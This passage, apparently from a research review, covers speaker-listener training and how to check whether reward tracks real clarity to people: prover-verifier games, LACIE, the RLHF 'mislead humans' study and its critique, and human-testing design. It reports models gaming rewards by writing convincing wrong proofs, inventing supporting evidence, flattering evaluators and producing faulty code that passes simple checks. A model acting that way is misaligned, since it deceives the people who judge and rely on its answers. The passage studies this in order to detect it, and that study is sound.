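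People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. Early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have one small error in an otherwise sound argument. This suggests that the small verifier and people miss similar errors, as they must if the verifier's rewards are to make solutions clearer to people.

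The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made them better at the task. In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tested a version with no roles, in which the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier and the verifier was retrained on the results. The verifiers became more robust, but people's accuracy did not change significantly, so retraining a listener may not be enough to make a speaker clearer.

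The method also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of fairly easy problems and measured clarity only by how well people could judge correctness in a short time.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a second model could avoid it by rewriting the first model's finished solution for the reader, so that the first could reason in whatever way works best.

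Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system with smaller models. They trained a solver to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier without changing the answers, and a sneaky translator wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

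| Model | Correct answers, % |
|---|---:|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| One prover trained to be both correct and convincing | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly lower the accuracy. The last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kirchner and colleagues' own prover lost much less accuracy. Kim and Lee put that prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. They also point out that their own single prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

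When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to present the wrong answer. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for making that answer convincing, but they did not test the translations on people. The solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which could make them easier to check or only make them look more trustworthy.

The theory doesn't settle this either. Kim and Lee prove that an ideal outcome of their game has a faithful translator and a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, but the proof assumes perfect players. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) criticises much of the research on verification for assuming that the checker makes no mistakes.

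### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

People often ask a model questions whose answers they don't know and can't check, so they have to rely on how sure the model sounds. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to sound sure only when they are likely to be right.

Their speaker answers trivia questions, and the learned listener accepts or rejects each answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instructed the listener, the language model Mistral-7B, to ignore its prior knowledge of the subject. Because it had trouble doing so, they replaced the answer in the text with a placeholder, which left only the wording around it. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

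| Answer | Listener's decision | Reward for acceptance alone | Rank in LACIE |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Right | Accept | 1 | Joint best |
| Wrong | Reject | 0 | Joint best |
| Right | Reject | 0 | Third |
| Wrong | Accept | 1 | Worst |

Suppose the outcomes in this ranking have the invented values 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the speaker's answer has probability $p$ of being right. If the listener always accepts answers that sound sure and rejects answers that sound unsure, sounding sure earns $2p$ on average and sounding unsure earns $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. Sounding sure is therefore better only when $p$ is above two thirds.

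Stengel-Eskin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 questions and compared answers to the same question. This produced about 14,000 pairs in which one answer ranked above the other, and the speaker learned to prefer the higher-ranked one. For example, it would learn to prefer a hesitant wrong answer to a confident wrong one.

How well the listener's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones can be measured by the chance that a random right answer gets a higher probability than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. For a Mistral-7B speaker, the figure was 54% before training, 58% after training the speaker to prefer right answers to wrong ones without using the listener, and 74% with LACIE. Taking the listener into account therefore improved the separation beyond what training for correctness achieved.

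In the test with people, five annotators accepted or rejected answers that they were told came from a teammate in a trivia game. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out questions whose answers the annotators knew.

| Speaker | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

The annotators accepted 76% of the untrained speaker's wrong answers and 41% of the LACIE speaker's, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The 35-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points if the judgements are independent, and with only five annotators the uncertainty is probably larger. Some of the drop may come from the LACIE speaker declining to answer, which it did for about a quarter of questions in the tests with the model listener, up from less than 1%.

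The model listener accepted 76% of right answers before training and 55% after. People showed no such drop, so the results with the model listener were too pessimistic in this respect.

LACIE used a fixed listener, but the speaker had little opportunity to exploit it. The listener judged only answers the speaker had produced before training, so the speaker could not search for odd wording that the listener happened to accept. The trained speaker still picked up some habits that people might dislike, such as remarking that a question was obvious when it was sure of the answer.

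### Would human approval be a better reward?

Both methods need an answer key. An alternative that doesn't is to reward the speaker when people approve of its answers, but people can also be persuaded to accept wrong answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. As in most such training, the reward stood in for people's judgement, and people took part only in the tests.

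For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

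The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, much less than it takes to read the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. The table gives percentages before and after training. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
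|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After the model's training, people's approval of its outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become careless. In each setting, at least 71% of the evaluators made mistakes more often.

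The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the checks people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

### A dispute over the evidence

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, argues that errors in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received no passage, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded.

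Fluri and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, questions with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the change of model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

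They did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short. But a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, says they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues defend the design. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

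The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training has effects this large, but it does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The two experiments with questions are also consistent with each other. Training made wrong answers more persuasive when the listener could not check them, and it made answers more accurate when the listener had the passage. Replacing the listener with a person would help only if that person had the time and information to check.

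Other evidence shows that satisfaction can rise while truthfulness falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training a model on feedback raised the share of its replies with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions about products for sale, the training also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Questions of value may have no correct answers to check against, and people's ratings can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an opinion on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A listener trained on such ratings would learn verdicts that depend partly on who did the rating.

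## How can one check that the reward tracks real understanding?

A speaker's reward can rise because its messages have become clearer or because it has learned to exploit its listener's mistakes. The checks that distinguish these two cases differ mainly in the resources they need. Some need only the text of the messages, others need extra listener models, and the most informative need people. A developer can run the checks that don't need people throughout training and use people for a few larger tests.

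### Checking the text

The drift measures described earlier need only a language model and a captioning model. They can detect ungrammatical or false messages, but not true sentences to which the agents have given a private meaning.

Older metrics such as BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr score a message by counting the words and phrases it shares with text that people wrote for the same purpose. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2020) proposed scoring a message by what a listener does with it instead. The score is $-\log L(t \mid u)$, where $L(t \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener assigns to the target $t$ given the message $u$. This is the same quantity that a speaker trains on.

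Researchers collected about 5,200 descriptions for a game with three colours. Some picked out the target, some fitted both the target and another colour, and some described the wrong colour. A good score should rank the three kinds in that order. People's choices correlated with this ranking at 0.70, two listener models' scores at 0.58 and 0.55, and the overlap scores at 0.36 to 0.48. People had an advantage because the researchers had kept a description of the first kind only if at least two out of three people understood it.

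In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 37 people followed written directions through photographed buildings in nearly 12,000 attempts. On 340 of the routes, people reached the goal 75% of the time with human directions and 48% with those from the better of two neural generators. When the researchers randomly swapped direction words in the human text, such as "left" and "right", success fell to 59%. These swaps leave most of the wording intact, so they hardly change scores that count shared words. None of the four overlap scores tested predicted how well people would do.

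### Held-out listeners

If a speaker's score rises with its training listener but not with a held-out one, the speaker has probably learned a private code, as the gibberish speakers with 51,000 tokens did. This test can't detect errors that both listeners share.

Shared errors are more likely when the models are related. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described invented flags in at most five words, and listeners tried to pick the right flag out of ten. With ordinary descriptions, four listener models averaged 80% accuracy, close to the 85% accuracy of 15 human participants. But the GPT listener did better than people with these descriptions and in two harder conditions. Using another GPT model as the held-out listener would therefore have overstated how well people understood the speaker.

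A language model can also be better than people at working out what a text is for. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) tested how well a model and people could identify which of three questions a text answered. The model was right 76% of the time and people 60%.

The held-out listener also has to be good at the particular task. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of colour games between people. With three plain patches, the best model picked the target 87.5% of the time and people 90.0%. With three grids of nine patches each, the same model scored 66.5% and people 92.7%. The models tended to answer "right" if the description contained that word, even when it referred to a patch inside a grid. The human players could ask each other questions and the models couldn't, but this was true of both games.

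Wright and Suhr rejected CogVLM-Grounding as a held-out listener, although an earlier comparison had found it to be the best model at finding described objects. It rarely found objects from long descriptions, so it would have penalised wordy speakers that people understood well.

With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, success rates across nine model speakers correlate at 0.81 with those of human listeners. This check still missed a clear failure. One speaker, trained with the ordinary listener and the before-first-hit rule, scored about the same as the untrained speaker with Qwen but 8 points lower with people.

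### Testing every speaker with every listener

Joint listeners need a further check, because each speaker has its own. A table of joint scores therefore compares speakers that took different tests.

Pairing every speaker with every listener helps separate real improvement from private conventions. A speaker or listener that has improved scores higher with all its partners, while a private convention raises only the score of the pair that shares it. Suppose speakers A and B score 95% and 93% with their own listeners but 70% and 72% with each other's. Each pair then gains more than 20 points from habits the other pair doesn't share. The earlier experiments with user simulators used this method to expose an assistant that had adapted to its training partner. The method needs no people, but it can't detect an error that all the listeners make.

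Lazaridou and colleagues tested 13 speakers with a joint listener, the fixed listener and people, but did not swap joint listeners between speakers. Nine are the English-using speakers in the earlier table. The other four send human-written captions, and their success rates in per cent were as follows.

| How the speaker picks a human caption | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
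| At random | 74 | 72 | 81 |
| Least overlap with the distractor's captions | 73 | 82 | 87 |
| Product of experts | 88 | 85 | 93 |
| Noisy channel | 78 | 83 | 88 |

The correlation between a listener's scores $x_i$ and people's scores $y_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the 13 speakers. People's average is 78.5, and their squared deviations from it add up to 953.2. The noisy-channel speaker that writes its own captions, for example, is 7.1 points above the fixed listener's average and 7.5 above people's, so it adds 53 to the sum of products. The full sums are these.

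| | Fixed listener | Joint listeners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 76.9 | 83.0 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 562.9 | 624.0 |
| Sum of products with people's deviations | 616.5 | −148.0 |
| Correlation with people | 0.84 | −0.19 |

The last row comes from $616.5 / \sqrt{562.9 \times 953.2}$ and $-148.0 / \sqrt{624.0 \times 953.2}$. The fixed listener's score was therefore a good guide to which speaker people would understand best, while a joint listener's score was not useful for this.

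With only 13 speakers, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.54 to 0.95 for the fixed listener and from −0.67 to 0.40 for the joint ones. The fixed listener's correlation also depends partly on the speaker that repeated "camping", which everyone found hard. Without that speaker it is 0.76.

### Agreement on averages and on single messages

A listener can rank speakers correctly and still be wrong about their individual messages. Suppose people understand 80% of a speaker's messages and a listener also succeeds on 80%, but the two sets are unrelated. Both succeed on 64% of the messages, both fail on 4%, and they disagree about the remaining 32%. The gap between their overall success rates is still zero. If the two rates matched like this for every speaker, they would correlate perfectly across speakers.

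Training, however, rewards individual messages. In this example, a person would be no more likely to understand a rewarded message than any other message from that speaker. To train a speaker well, the listener has to agree with people about which of several messages for the same target is clearer.

Zhao and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.2 means 60% of pairs are in the same order. The table compares automatic scores with people's success at following the directions, where a success counts for less if the person took a detour. The ranges are 90% intervals.

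| Score | Ranking nine sets of directions | Ranking single directions |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLEU | −0.22 to 0.00 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| SPICE | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Three model followers, averaged | 0.00 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations mentioned in two texts. It ranked whole sets of directions well, but its scores for single directions were too noisy to be useful. The model followers, which are learned listeners for this task, did better on single directions and worse on whole sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results on whole sets to the sets' unfamiliar styles, such as directions built from templates. Averaging three followers worked slightly better than using one, but still put only about 60% of single directions in the right order.

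More recent models have the same problem. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with abstract shapes, most of the four vision-language models reached about 80% accuracy in the later rounds when they received the transcripts in their original order. But their accuracy on individual messages correlated with people's at only 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two random halves of the human participants.

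The ceiling for a model is higher than 0.42, because the models' results were compared with the average of all the participants, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. By the standard correction, a perfect predictor would reach about 0.77. Some of the disagreement came from descriptions that called part of a shape a "leg" or an "arm", where the models fell further behind people than usual. The models had one advantage, since they received the correct answers to earlier rounds, while people learned only whether they had been right.

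User simulators also need to be judged on each conversation, not only on their average scores. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulator that stays on task in half its conversations and sounds natural in the other half. Its averages could look good even though no conversation was usable, because none was both on task and natural.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) tests whether a judge model can tell simulated conversations from real ones, and compares ratings of assistants in simulated conversations with people's ratings in real ones. The second check is closer to what training requires, because a simulator can write like a person and still favour the wrong assistant.

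### Rechecking the listener after training

The correlation of 0.84 came from speakers that had never trained on the fixed listener. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of them on it, the listener-human gap grew by an average of 5 points. The correlation across those four speakers was 0.85 before retraining and 0.90 after, so it did not reflect the larger gap. A correlation does not change when all the scores rise by the same amount.

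A more relevant test is whether the gains with the listener match the gains with people. The four speakers gained 4, 9, 12 and 4 points with the listener and 6, −3, 5 and 1 with people, a correlation of −0.09. Four speakers are too few for a reliable figure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a listener that compares existing speakers well will also predict which speakers improve with training.

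The listener therefore has to be tested on messages from the current speaker. In Wright and Suhr's experiments, the listener Qwen2.5-VL found the target from 89% of human descriptions, close to people's 92.5%. It found the target from 46% of the untrained speaker's descriptions, compared with 75% for people. Qwen had to meet a stricter criterion than people in both cases, so the criterion alone probably doesn't explain why the gap grew from 3.5 points to 29 when the source of the messages changed. The listener underrated the speaker here, but training tends to produce messages that a listener overrates.

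To check calibration, a developer can take several hundred current messages, have a person act on each, and group them by the listener's confidence. The calibration error is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big| \text{listener}_b - \text{people}_b \big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ messages are in group $b$, $\text{listener}_b$ is the average probability the listener gives the target and $\text{people}_b$ is the share of people who pick it. Suppose the listener averages 95% on 300 messages that people understand 80% of the time, and 55% on 100 messages that people understand 60% of the time. The error is $0.75 \times 15 + 0.25 \times 5$, or 12.5 points.

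Zhou and colleagues based the success-rate score in their User-Sim Index on a version of this formula. Even a perfect simulator would have had some error, because small groups differ by chance.

Messages that the listener rates very highly are worth adding to the random sample, because training produces more and more of them. Ambiguous messages are also useful. Newman and colleagues' simpler listener gave them probabilities near zero or one, probably because its training had encouraged confident answers.

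### Designing the test with people

Participants should act on the message instead of rating it. Zhao and colleagues had people both follow and rate directions. People rated the better neural generator's directions 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for human directions in which the direction words had been swapped. But they reached the goal only 48% of the time with the generator's directions, compared with 59% with the altered human ones.

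Zhao and colleagues also recorded how long people took and how much of their surroundings they looked at, because success alone may not show how much effort a task required. Short times can be misleading because some people may give up early. Comparing times only on successful attempts avoids part of this problem.

Some test items should use messages written by people. These show the highest realistic success rate for the task and help identify participants who aren't paying attention. Excluding participants for mistakes on the speaker's messages would remove the misunderstandings that the test is meant to count. Human messages with deliberate errors, such as swapped directions, show whether the test can detect a known fault.

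Participants should also be new to the speaker, because someone who has played 50 rounds may have learned odd habits that a new user would not know. Zhao and colleagues looked for changes in performance over time and found no sign of adaptation. If different speakers are tested in separate sessions, as in Lazaridou and colleagues' tests, including the same human-written items in every session would help show whether a higher score comes from a better speaker or a better group of participants.

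Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Their participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, so the results of even a careful test like this may not apply to other users.

### How many judgements to collect

The 95% margin of about 4 points given earlier, for 400 independent trials and a success rate of 80%, comes from

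$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

Comparing two speakers takes more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, each speaker needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 80% and 75%, this is $7.85 \times 0.3475 / 0.0025$, or about 1,090. With 400 trials per speaker, the test would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. About 290 trials per speaker are enough to tell 80% from 70%.

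Testing two speakers with 1,090 trials each would cost at least \$109 at Wright and Suhr's rate of at least five cents per message. That is a small fraction of the \$3,200 estimated earlier for using people throughout a training run.

The formula assumes independent trials, and several judgements of one message are not independent. If individuals in Wright and Suhr's test succeeded about 77% of the time and their judgements were unrelated, all three would have agreed on 47% of the items. They agreed on 77.4%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between judgements of the same item. Three judgements are then worth

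$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.6} \approx 1.4$$

independent ones. Testing new messages is therefore a better way to estimate a speaker's average than asking more people about the same ones. Checking agreement on single messages does need several people per message, because one person's mistake says little about the message. A developer could collect one judgement for most messages and ten for a smaller set.

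### A stopping rule

Suppose a developer tests 400 new messages with new participants before training and after every 200 updates, and gives the same messages to the training listener. As an illustration, training could stop when both of these conditions hold:

- The listener-human gap is more than 5 points larger than it was before training.
- Human success is no higher than at the previous check.

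If human success stayed at 80% and the listener's score did not change, the measured gap would still grow by more than 5 points by chance at about 4% of checks. The chance of this happening at least once rises over a long run, so the test before training should be larger than the others.

Lazaridou and colleagues' retrained speakers show why the rule needs both conditions. The rule would stop the multi-task speaker, whose gap grew by 12 points while its success with people slipped. It doesn't require proof of harm, only the lack of any visible benefit to people. The product-of-experts speaker's gap grew by 7 points, but people understood it more often, so a rule based only on the gap would have stopped a speaker that was probably still improving.

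After stopping, the developer would normally keep the version that people understood best. Its score will be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. If five versions were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The chosen version therefore needs a new test. For 1,000 updates, the six checks would take 2,400 judgements and cost at least \$120.

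| Check | Detects | Misses | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Drift measures | Broken or false messages | Private meanings | None |
| Held-out listener | Codes that work with one listener | Errors the models share | None |
| Every speaker with every listener | Conventions within one pair | Errors the models share | None |
| Calibration on current messages | Misplaced confidence | Changes later in training | About 400 |
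| People during training | Falling human success, whatever the cause | Small changes, and extra effort unless measured | About 400 per check |
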